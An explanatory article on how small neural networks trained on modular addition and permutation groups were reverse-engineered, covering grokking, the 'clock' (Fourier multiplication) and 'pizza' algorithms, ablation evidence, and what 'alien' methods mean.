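# Unexpected algorithms in small trained networks and how they acquired names

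## Modular addition, groups and the small networks trained on them

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples through the formula and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the answers are right, but nobody specifies how the network should reach those answers. Since 2022, researchers have worked out the methods that several small networks learned for arithmetic and for multiplying permutations, and have given them names such as the clock, the pizza and group composition via representations. Few people had predicted these methods. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its weights and internal activity.

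### Modular addition and groups

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. The meeting ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12. The general rule is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, divide by a fixed whole number p, called the modulus, and keep the remainder. For example, 100 + 50 = 37 (mod 113). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the canonical problem for studying how networks learn, since it takes one line to define and still produces complicated behaviour in training.

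Modular addition is also the simplest example of a group operation. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. The result of combining several elements must not depend on how they are bracketed, one element (the identity) must leave every other unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition mod 113. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 40 is 73, because 40 + 73 = 113, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 113.

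The other group that matters here is S5, the set of all ways to rearrange five objects. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them, and combining two means carrying out one and then the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two places of ABCDE and then places two and three gives BCADE, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) treat addition mod 113 as a special case of combining group elements. Their main case is the permutation group S5, which they chose because, by Cayley's theorem, every finite group is isomorphic to a subgroup of some group of permutations.

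### The data and the networks

Each task can be written as a table, with a row for every possible first element, a column for every possible second element and the answer in each cell. The experimenter hides some of the cells and trains the network on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who started this line of experiments with *Grokking*, compare filling in the hidden cells to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

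They also gave the network each element as a separate abstract symbol, a choice that most later work has kept. The input for 57 contains no digits and nothing that marks it as close to 58, and the input for a permutation doesn't record which object goes where. Addition mod 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers mod 97 are thus the same task for the network, since renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. Any circle or other algebraic structure that later appears in the weights must therefore come from the pattern of answers.

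The tables are small enough for a researcher to check a network on every input it could ever receive, which is not feasible for a network that handles text or images. For p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested on the rest. The table for S5 has 14,400 pairs and 120 possible answers, and is still used in *ILDR* (2026), a study of early signs of late generalisation. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of that table.

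The simplest of the networks has no more than four stages, and the S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues shows them well:

1. A lookup table turns the first symbol into a list of 256 numbers, its embedding. A separate table does the same for the second symbol, because order matters.
2. Each of 128 neurons takes a weighted sum of these numbers, its preactivation.
3. The neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive result and turns a negative one into zero.
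4. Each of the 120 possible answers receives a score, its logit, which is a weighted sum of the 128 neuron outputs. The answer with the highest logit is the network's output.

He and colleagues write a close relative of this network in one line:

f(x, y) = Σₘ ξₘ · σ(⟨hₓ + h_y, θₘ⟩)

Here hₓ and h_y are the embeddings of the two inputs, θₘ holds the input weights of neuron m, σ is the ReLU, and ξₘ is the list of that neuron's contributions to the p logits. The angle brackets stand for a weighted sum. The formula adds the two embeddings but never multiplies them. If a method needs the product of a quantity computed from x and one computed from y, the network has to get that product, or a substitute, from the ReLU's nonlinearity.

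Some of the networks also have an attention layer. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind large language models. Its input is the string "a b =", with each of the three symbols represented by an embedding of 128 numbers. The attention layer gathers information from the positions of a and b into the position of the equals sign by taking averages whose proportions depend on the inputs. The result passes through 512 ReLU neurons to produce 113 logits. Since attention multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another, it gives the network a second way to compute a product. Zhong and colleagues trained networks both with ordinary attention and with its proportions held fixed, and the difference mattered a good deal.

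### Waves on p points

The network represents each input from 0 to 112 as an embedding of 128 numbers. Plotting the number at one position, say the fifth, against the input gives a curve of 113 points. In trained networks, these curves tend to look like waves.

A wave of frequency k on p points is the list of values cos(2πkx/p), or sin(2πkx/p), for x = 0, 1, …, p − 1. For p = 113 and k = 14, each increase of 1 in x turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees. After 113 steps the angle has made exactly 14 full turns, so the wave has the same value at 113 as at 0, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires. At whole-number points, frequencies k and 113 − k (such as 14 and 99) give identical cosines and sines that differ only in sign, so there are 56 distinct nonzero frequencies rather than 112.

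These waves can describe any list of 113 numbers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the informal write-up that preceded the paper by Nanda and colleagues, explains that one constant list, 56 cosines and 56 sines make 113 mutually independent lists, and that every list of 113 numbers is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The discrete Fourier transform calculates the weights, from which the original list can be recovered exactly.

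For most lists, the description by frequency is no shorter than the original, because it uses all 56 frequencies. Weights are sparse in frequency when a few frequencies describe them almost completely. Random weights are not sparse in this way, as Nanda (2024) points out in the conference talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, so sparsity in a trained network is a product of training. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, only six of the 56 frequencies had any appreciable size in the embedding.

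Sparsity can also hold neuron by neuron without holding for the network as a whole. He and colleagues trained 512 neurons on addition mod 23, where there are just 11 frequencies. Each neuron's weights followed a single cosine almost perfectly, yet between them the neurons covered all 11. (Permutations have no circle to run round. Their counterpart to a frequency is an irreducible representation, a way of writing the elements as matrices.)

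### Grokking

Researchers were first drawn to these networks by an oddity in how they learn. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division mod 97. Within 1,000 training steps it was nearly perfect on the pairs in its training set. On the hidden pairs it showed very little improvement until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Normally a network that has memorised its examples and fails on new ones has stopped making useful progress. Power and colleagues called the late jump grokking. It raised the question of what had changed inside the network while it seemed to be making no progress, and the networks were small enough to examine.

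*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a widely cited explanation in which two circuits compete. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. One circuit memorises the training pairs. It forms quickly, but with each additional pair it needs larger weights to produce equally confident answers. The other computes the answer by a general method. It forms slowly, but the weights it needs do not grow with the number of pairs. Weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls all weights towards zero, then gradually shifts strength to the circuit that needs smaller weights. The theory predicts that a network that has already generalised should return to memorising if training continues on a much smaller set of pairs. Nobody had tested this prediction before Varma and colleagues, whose experiment confirmed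 it.

Researchers still dispute how much grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found in controlled comparisons that weight decay was the main influence on whether and when grokking occurred. But Power and colleagues saw grokking in their division experiment with weight decay switched off. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), Gning and Dohmatob prove that grokking can occur without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve on paper, where one weak but reliable signal competes with many irrelevant ones. That model does no modular arithmetic, so the proof does not show what happens in the networks described here. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026),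 a 2026 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found that the support for each explanation of grokking varies with the task and the architecture.

For the question of alien methods, the cause of the jump matters less than its result. A network that correctly answers thousands of pairs hidden from it during training must have some method beyond recalling stored answers.

### Taking a network apart

Reverse engineering a network means working back from its weights to a description of the method it uses. Nanda compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In practice, researchers look for a regular pattern, such as a wave, guess a formula for some part of the network, and then test the guess, mostly with two kinds of measurement.

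Variance explained measures how closely a formula reproduces a set of numbers taken from the network. It equals 1 minus the sum of the formula's squared errors divided by the sum of the numbers' squared deviations from their average. A perfect formula scores 100%, and one that does no better than the average scores 0%. A single score is hard to interpret alone. For example, Zhong and colleagues cut one of their networks down to a single frequency and fitted two candidate formulas to its logits. One scored about 75%, which might have looked like a good fit if the other had not scored about 99%.

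Ablation means removing part of a network's computation, such as a neuron, a frequency or a direction (a particular weighted combination of neuron outputs), and seeing what the network can no longer do. Nanda and colleagues had reason to think that their transformer read its answers from ten directions among its 512 neurons. They tracked the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Deleting everything except those ten directions reduced the loss to half its original value. These results suggest that the network needs the ten directions and little else from its neurons.

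A good ablation also has a control. In tests on addition mod 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) keeps or removes the frequencies with the largest weights, then does the same with randomly chosen frequencies. The results also suggest that the network relies on a small set of frequencies. But an ablation can only show which parts matter, not what they compute, and two quite different methods may depend on the same frequencies.

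### Three senses of "alien"

A network may perform a task by a method that people who know the task would neither have predicted nor recognised at first sight. "Alien", a natural label for such a method, conflates three conditions that each need separate evidence.

A method is unfamiliar if nobody has described it before, so it stops being unfamiliar once it is published. Chughtai and colleagues report that they knew of no earlier description of the algorithm they found for groups, although its ingredients all come from an established branch of algebra.

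A method is unintuitive if a reader can check each step of its description but still finds the whole hard to picture. Zhong and colleagues describe the pizza algorithm as "less intuitive, but comprehensible". How intuitive a method seems depends on the reader. Most people will find a sum of cosines an unusual way to store a number, but it will seem fairly ordinary to someone who works with Fourier transforms every day.

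*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "Alien Concepts" for ideas that play a part in a model's computation but have no workable translation into human terms. It distinguishes them from machine concepts that people could learn with enough effort or a good enough explanation. It also conjectures, without argument, that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that matter to their behaviour.

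The idea needs to be somewhat more precise before anyone can apply it to a real network. A complete list of the weights is always available and is a kind of description, but an adequate description should presumably be much shorter and let a person work out what the network will answer and why.

A failed attempt to describe a network is only weak evidence that no adequate description exists, though a single adequate description shows that one does. When an audience member asked Nanda how one might show that a network is beyond interpretation, he replied that this is very hard to distinguish from "a skill issue" on the part of the interpreter.

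For each network that follows, we should ask in which of these senses its method was alien when researchers first examined it, and in which, if any, it was still alien after they had described and named it.

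## One network taken apart: modular addition by rotation

Power and colleagues did not work out what general method their networks had found, but they had a clue. When they plotted the embeddings of a network trained on addition mod 97 in two dimensions, the numbers formed a circle (Quanta Magazine, *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, 2024).

Neel Nanda took up the problem in 2022. In a short blog post, *Interlude*, he describes having left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier to take time off and try independent research. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he explains that he was on holiday and "got extremely nerd-sniped". His co-author Tom Lieberum had found that a one-layer transformer would grok and that its internal activity was strongly periodic. Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights, and he and his colleagues published the full analysis in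 2023.

### The network and its training

The network is the one-layer transformer described earlier. Its attention layer has four heads, each a separate copy of the averaging mechanism with its own proportions. The network has no LayerNorm, a rescaling step found in most transformers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on addition mod 113 for 40,000 epochs, with a high weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. In each epoch, the training program ran all the training pairs through the network and then adjusted the weights once.

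The network grokked at about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on the hidden pairs rose to nearly 100%. By the end of training, its loss on these pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it typically gave the right answer a probability of almost exactly 1.

Transformers have a path that lets information skip the neurons and go straight to the output. Cutting that path left this network's accuracy unchanged. The logits therefore depend almost entirely on the 512 neuron outputs, through a single 113 × 512 table of weights, which we call the output map. This early finding made the analysis easier.

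### Turning addition into rotation

A number a can be represented as a turn through a/113 of a full circle. Turning by a and then by b is the same as turning by a + b. A full circle doesn't change where a rotation ends, so the turn for a + b ends at the same position as the turn for its remainder after division by 113. The same holds if every turn is k times as large, for any whole number k from 1 to 112. This k is the frequency, and the angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113.

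A network can store an angle as the coordinates of a point on a circle, (cos(wa), sin(wa)). Rotating any point (x, y) through a further angle wb moves it to (x cos(wb) − y sin(wb), x sin(wb) + y cos(wb)). Putting the coordinates for a in place of x and y gives the angle-sum identities of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

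Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses these identities in four steps:

1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a handful of frequencies. Calculating a sine sounds hard for a network, but it only needs the sine at 113 points, and a lookup table can hold those as easily as any other 113 numbers.
2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these values in pairs, which gives cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)).
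3. The output map gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc). Geometrically, this turns the circle back by c. The right c undoes the rotation completely and scores cos(0) = 1, the highest value a cosine can take.
4. The output map also adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

Only the second step is difficult for a network. The third is a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer c and can be stored in the weights.

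For example, consider 100 + 50 = 37 (mod 113) at frequency 14. The number 100 corresponds to a rotation of 12 full turns plus 140.2 degrees, and 50 to six full turns plus 70.1 degrees. The leftover angles add up to 210.3 degrees. The number 37 corresponds to four full turns plus 210.3 degrees, so undoing that rotation leaves an angle of zero and gives a score of 1. Undoing the rotation for 38 instead overshoots by 44.6 degrees and gives a score of 0.71.

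Nanda and colleagues named this method Fourier multiplication. "Fourier" refers to the waves the network uses to represent its inputs, and "multiplication" to the products of waves in the second step. The name can mislead, since the network never multiplies a by b. In the 2022 write-up, Nanda had mostly called the method the generalising algorithm, after its role. Zhong and colleagues later renamed it the clock.

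### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle a single frequency would be enough, because the right answer always scores highest, but its margin over the next-best answer is tiny. At frequency 14, eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to 356.8 degrees, almost a full turn. The answer eight away from the right one therefore scores 0.9985, just 0.0015 less than the right answer. Changing the frequency doesn't widen the margin, because the 113 numbers always occupy the same 113 evenly spaced points on the circle, only in a different order. At frequency 1, for instance, the next-best answer is the number right after the correct one.

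The network converts scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so a lead of 0.0015 would make the right answer only 1.0015 times as probable as the next most probable answer.

Adding frequencies solves this, because a wrong answer that comes close on one circle is usually far off on another. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each counts equally, the scores are as follows:

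| Distance from the right answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

All five waves peak together at the right answer (constructive interference) and partly cancel everywhere else. The highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 away from the right one, and its score is 2.41 lower. To get the same gap from a single frequency, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,600. That would take much larger weights, which weight decay discourages.

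The particular frequencies seem arbitrary. Nanda and colleagues trained the same network four more times from different random starting weights, and each run produced a network that used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

### How the network multiplies

As the previous section explained, adding two embeddings never yields a product, so the second step needs a nonlinear operation. The network has two kinds and uses both.

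In two of the four attention heads, the attention weights vary with the inputs as a wave of a single frequency, 35 in one head and 52 in the other. Each of these heads also passes along mostly information of that same frequency, so applying the weights multiplies one wave by another. The attention weights in the other two heads vary in opposite ways and cancel, so these heads do no useful multiplication and their net effect is to make the embedding's waves larger. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads make up for it.

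The neurons multiply too, which surprised Nanda. He had expected attention to do this work, and a ReLU only cuts off negative values. But consider a neuron that computes ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)). If cos(wa) is 1, raising cos(wb) from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, from 1.5 to 2.5. If cos(wa) is −1, the same change raises the output by only 0.5, because the ReLU cuts off part of the range. The effect of one wave depends on the value of the other, as it does in a product. According to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, this neuron's output is approximately

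0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

The last term is one of the products that the angle-sum identities require. The output map has to combine many neurons so that the other terms cancel.

Nanda and colleagues described each neuron by a formula of this kind with nine terms: a constant, the four single waves, and the four products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The 2022 write-up calls the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted", and later researchers found that a simpler formula fits such neurons.

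### Four lines of evidence

The first evidence is that almost everything in the network is periodic. The embedding uses six frequencies, five of which matter later in the network. The outputs of individual neurons and the proportions in the attention heads also repeat regularly as the inputs change. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the logits over both inputs at once. Only 20 of the 12,769 components were of appreciable size, and these were the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five frequencies. Such regularity is very unlikely to be chance, but the paper calls this evidence only "suggestive", since a different method could use the same waves.

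The output map gives a sharper test. If the network uses this algorithm, the map should contain only ten patterns, cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each of the five frequencies. It should therefore have rank 10, although a table with its dimensions could have a rank of up to 113. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the map from those ten patterns, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the map's total magnitude.

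Each pattern in the output map goes with one direction, a particular weighted combination of the 512 neuron outputs. The algorithm predicts what each direction should contain. The direction that feeds cos(wc) should carry cos(w(a+b)), and the one that feeds sin(wc) should carry sin(w(a+b)). Across the ten directions, a single term of the predicted form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest components were

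44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The angle-sum identity requires these two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they very nearly are. To my mind—

and probably to most readers'—this is the most telling result in the paper, because it tests the identity itself and not just the presence of waves.

The 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.4 million in total, also fit the rotation algorithm. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explained 95% of their variance.

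The third line of evidence comes from examining the neurons individually. For 433 of the 512, or 84.6%, the nine-term formula at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The formula fit the other 79 less well. Neurons of a given frequency also connect to the output almost entirely through waves of that frequency. The 44 neurons of frequency 14, for example, contribute almost only cos(wc) and sin(wc) at frequency 14.

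This evidence shows that the predicted quantities are present in the network, but not that the network uses them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate the difference with block letters spelling a word that are thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. A researcher has to intervene on the network to show that it uses the quantities.

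Nanda and colleagues therefore ran a series of ablations:

- Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.
- Replacing the 433 well-described neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
- Keeping only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons' outputs lowered the loss by 77%.

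The loss was already close to zero, so even a 70% fall means the network became only slightly more confident in answers that were already right. The improvements are still informative, because deleting a working part of a network should make it worse. The deleted material probably includes remnants of memorisation, since the network's loss was still a little lower on its training pairs than on the hidden ones.

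Some of these tests are open to a fair objection. To remove a frequency, the researchers had to run all 12,769 pairs through the network, collect the results in one table and edit it. No network working on one pair at a time could do that. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda called it "a kind of weird thing to do and reasonable to take issue with". The objection doesn't apply to the test in the previous section, in which deleting the output map's ten directions among the neurons made the network worse than uniform guessing. Those directions can be deleted for each pair separately.

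### Three phases of training

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss measures how well the rotation method would do without interference from memorised answers, and is calculated by keeping only the key frequencies in the logits. Excluded loss measures how well the network could do from memory alone, and is calculated on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed.

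Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training answers. Its training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the key frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network computed more of its training answers by rotation. From epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on the hidden pairs jumped only then.

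So the sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual change that had taken thousands of epochs. This rules out one early idea about grokking, that the network moves at random among equally good solutions until it finds a general one. But researchers can calculate the two measures only once they know the finished algorithm, and even then they can't use them to predict when the sudden improvement will come. Nanda accepted both criticisms in the AXRP interview.

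### How far one dissection reaches

Taking one network apart can show that it uses a particular method, and therefore that ordinary training can produce that method, but not how common the method is. To investigate this, Nanda and colleagues checked other networks: the four repeat runs, networks with two layers, networks for addition mod 53 and mod 109, and networks trained on larger shares of the table or with a different form of regularisation. They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and learned to generalise used some variation of Fourier multiplication.

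The evidence is strong for the four repeat runs. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, well above the 4.73 of uniform guessing, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it. The sum of cosines fit other networks unevenly. It explained 99.0% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70% of the table, but only 63.9% for one trained on 80%, although that network also answered more than 99.95% of the hidden pairs correctly. The second network may therefore be doing something else that the formula doesn't describe.

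The checks on the other networks were also narrower than the original analysis. They tested for a few dominant frequencies, for cos(w(a+b)) among the neurons, and for cosines in the logits. They did not cover how each network formed its products, so two networks could pass while multiplying in different ways.

These findings may not carry over to larger models. Millière and Buckner note that toy models may differ from large language models in architecture, training objective and data as well as size. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of the tasks that networks now perform. Nanda largely agrees. In a later review of his work, posted under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he wrote that people overrate the algorithm, that his techniques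 were very specific to modular addition, and that the project's main value was proving that such reverse engineering is possible.

### Surprise and hindsight

Nanda stressed in the 2022 write-up that he had neither predicted the algorithm nor done anything to encourage it. He told AXRP that he spent a week and a half staring at the weights before he understood them, and another week or two refining the explanation. He called the method "emphatically not obvious in foresight". By the time of the interview, though, he also thought it was obviously how a neural network should do modular addition, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, said that it made a lot of sense once you saw it. Nanda later told Quanta Magazine that this is a sensible way to add "if you're built out of linear algebra". Rotations are easy to express as weighted sums, unlike dividing to find a remainder.

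The method was alien in the sense of unfamiliar, though perhaps only mildly so. Nanda described it as new to him, but he knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with it independently. It was also unintuitive. People who knew the mathematics got used to it within months, but most people would still find it an odd way to add.

The core of the method had a workable human description, so it was not alien in the strongest sense. A short formula with five frequencies and five coefficients is enough to predict the network's answers. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with this formula, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The description also explains the circle that Power and colleagues had seen, because plotting cos(wa) against sin(wa) for every a draws a circle.

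Some details of the network remained unexplained. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that the neurons don't use, and *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* does not explain why. One group of neurons belongs to no frequency and is always active, so its ReLUs change nothing, and Nanda was unsure what it was for. When he let training run past 40,000 epochs, the network went through another small, abrupt change at about epoch 43,000 and then began attending to the equals sign, for reasons he did not investigate.

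## Two architectures compared: the clock and the pizza

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart could multiply in its attention layer, and two of its heads did so. Zhong and colleagues looked at what happens when a network can't do this. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition mod 59. Model A has constant attention: the proportions in its attention layer are fixed, so the layer can only add the two embeddings together. Model B has ordinary attention. It learned the clock, the rotation method from the previous section. Model A learned a method that nobody had described before, which the researchers named the pizza. (The sentence that opens the paper's fourth section swaps the two models by mistake.)

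The models match in other respects. Both are the same size as Nanda and colleagues' transformer, but they take only a and b as input, without an equals sign. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 epochs and kept only networks that answered every pair held out of training correctly.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In both models, the two largest components of the embeddings placed the 59 numbers on a circle, so a circular embedding can't show which method a network uses.

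### Adding by averaging

The clock and the pizza both place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, with w = 2πk/p for frequency k. The clock then adds the angles, while the pizza averages the two points and reads the answer from the direction of their midpoint.

On an ordinary clock face, each number takes up 30 degrees, and 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12) works out as follows:

- **Clock:** 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, where 1 is.
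- **Pizza:** 10 is the point (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is the point (0, 1). Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees and at a distance of 0.26 from the centre. Doubling 15 degrees gives 30 degrees, where 1 is.

The doubling works because a line from the centre to the midpoint of two points on a circle cuts the angle between them in half. The midpoint's direction is therefore the average of the two angles, or exactly opposite to it. Twice the average is the sum. If the direction is the opposite one, doubling turns the extra 180 degrees into a full circle, which changes nothing. In the example, the average of 300 and 90 is 195 degrees, directly opposite 15 degrees, and twice 195 is 390. In symbols, the midpoint is

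cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The bracketed term gives a direction that depends only on a + b, and the factor in front depends only on a − b. The factor's absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre from that direction.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. For the sum 5 (mod 12), the midpoint of 2 + 3 is at 75 degrees and that of 8 + 9 is at 255 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. The twelve possible answers give twelve lines, and the points closest to any one line fill two opposite slices of the circle. The names describe where pairs with the same answer land. In the drawing by Zhong and colleagues, these pairs "collapse to a number on a clock" under one method and "are spread over two slices of pizza" under the other. The clock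 uses only the rim of the circle, whereas the pizza's midpoints lie all over the inside.

### How ReLUs double an angle

Averaging is easy for a network, since it is a weighted sum. Doubling the angle is harder, but absolute values are enough for a good approximation, and two ReLUs make an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues point out that

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

|cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Both equal 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and they never differ by more than 0.17. For a midpoint (x, y) in direction t, |x| − |y| is therefore roughly cos 2t times the midpoint's distance from the centre. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2, which is roughly sin 2t times that distance.

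For 10 + 3, the two results are 0.183 and 0.095. Together they give an angle of 27.4 degrees rather than 30. The nearest answer is still 1, because its neighbours 0 and 2 are at 0 and 60 degrees.

Trained networks use many more absolute values than this. Zhong and colleagues examined, weight by weight, a closely related network that has no attention and adds the two embeddings before its first layer of neurons. For one of its circles, the combined output of 44 neurons closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is the direction of the midpoint. This is a wave with the doubled angle, and the added 2 only shifts its starting point. The match confirms that the network doubles the angle, but listing the weights of all 44 neurons does not explain why their outputs add up to that wave.

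Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the pattern behind such weights. Each neuron has a preferred direction φ. It responds most strongly to midpoints in that direction and not at all to those more than 90 degrees away from it. Its output weights favour answers near the angle 2φ. When the midpoint lies in direction t, the active neurons are spread evenly on either side of t, so the answers they favour are spread evenly on either side of 2t. If the network had infinitely many neurons, with their preferred directions spaced evenly round the circle, the score of answer c would be

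∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc)

with the integral running over all φ. A real network replaces the integral with a sum over its neurons, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Since 2t is w(a + b), up to full turns, the highest score goes to c = a + b.

### Pairs on opposite sides

Unlike the clock, the pizza has trouble adding numbers that sit opposite each other on a clock face. The pairs 10 and 4 and 9 and 3 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, which has no direction. But 10 + 4 is 2 (mod 12) and 9 + 3 is 0, so the midpoint alone is not enough to find the sum. The clock gets both right because it adds the angles. For the first pair, 300 + 120 degrees comes to 60 degrees, which is 2, and for the second, 270 + 90 degrees comes to a full circle, which is 0.

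Since 59 is odd, no two of the 59 points on a circle are exactly opposite, but some come very close. Model A has three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. On the circle of frequency 17, two numbers that differ by 26 have their midpoint just 0.03 from the centre, so even a small error could give the wrong direction. On the other two circles, the same pair's midpoints are 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre, far enough to give a usable direction.

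Using several circles corrects most of the errors that a single circle produces. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's embedding to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. For all three main circles together, the paper reports an accuracy of 91.4% in the main text but 99.7% in a footnote and an appendix.

Model A also contains three weaker circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together. On a clock face with frequency 2, 10 and 4 both land at 240 degrees and 9 and 3 both land at 180 degrees, so each midpoint is as far from the centre as it can be. If w belongs to the main circle, the accompanying circle gives answer c the score

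−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

The minus sign reverses the direction of the midpoint. For 10 + 4, it turns 240 degrees into 60 degrees, which is the position of 2 on the main circle. For 9 + 3, it turns 180 degrees into 0 degrees, the position of 0. The angle doesn't need doubling here because the embedding has already doubled the frequency. When a and b are close together, the accompanying circle lowers the score of the right answer, but the main pizza works best for these pairs.

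This formula explained more than 97% of the variance in the logits when Model A had only one accompanying circle left. With all six circles, Model A answers every pair correctly, but the accompanying pizzas contribute little to that and reach only 16.7% accuracy on their own. They may matter more during training. In a constant-attention network stopped after 600 epochs, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying pizzas form early to make up for the main pizzas' failures, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

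### Telling the two methods apart

For each frequency, the two methods give answer c these scores:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a+b−c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The cosine that both formulas share equals 1 for the right answer. The clock therefore gives every right answer the same score, while the pizza's score depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a clock face, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both make 1, and the midpoint of each pair lies at 15 degrees. The pizza gives the answer a score of 0.97 for 0 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3.

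Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure called distance irrelevance. They take the logit of the correct answer for every pair of inputs and group the pairs by a − b. They then calculate the standard deviation within each group, average it over the groups, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A result near 0 means that a − b almost completely determines the logit, as in the pizza, while a result near 1 means that a − b has little effect on it. They regard values up to 0.4 as typical of the pizza and higher values as typical of the clock.

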